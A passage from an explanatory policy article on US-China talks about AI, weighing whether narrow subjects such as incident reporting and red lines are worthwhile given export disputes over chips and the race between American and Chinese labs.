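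The same researchers still want the talks to continue. They argue that terrorists and criminals with powerful models threaten both countries, and that both depend on financial systems and infrastructure that such people could attack. They also think communication matters more when the conditions for broad cooperation are missing. A government that distrusts its rival's intentions has more need of a way to ask about them.

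Their support comes with a condition that could cause trouble later. They call chips the most practically consequential and easily verified test of each side's sincerity. American officials have kept chips out of the AI talks, so a Chinese official who applied that test would conclude that Washington had failed it before the talks began. The AI talks can last only if Beijing judges them by whether they reduce accidents and attacks, and pursues its complaints about chips elsewhere.

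### Whether narrow talks distract from the race

Another objection is that all three subjects concern consequences of the race to build more capable AI, not the race itself. For example, an American and a Chinese laboratory might each want three more months to test a new model but not wait, because each fears that the other will release first. An incident channel might help them learn sooner that something had gone wrong, but it would not give them more time to test.

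ABC News reports that leaders of AI companies cite competition with Chinese firms as a key reason for continuing to build a technology they consider dangerous. Even when Amodei announced his slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

McGuire hopes the talks will address part of this problem through agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest constraints on American abilities. Triolo does not expect arms control, but he thinks the governments could define red lines for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much too soon, and would consider red lines and limits on releases only after regular contact had restored a minimum of trust.

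Whether the narrow subjects are a distraction depends on what the two governments would discuss instead. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a means of global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". If Bessent and He Lifeng stopped discussing incident reports, their governments would more likely go back to not talking about AI at all than start negotiating a cap on frontier models.

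The objection is stronger as a warning about politics. Bessent counted the understanding on military decisions among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, although it has no published text. A president who can announce such results every few months will feel less pressure to consider anything harder, and the two laboratories in the example would still be rushing through their tests.
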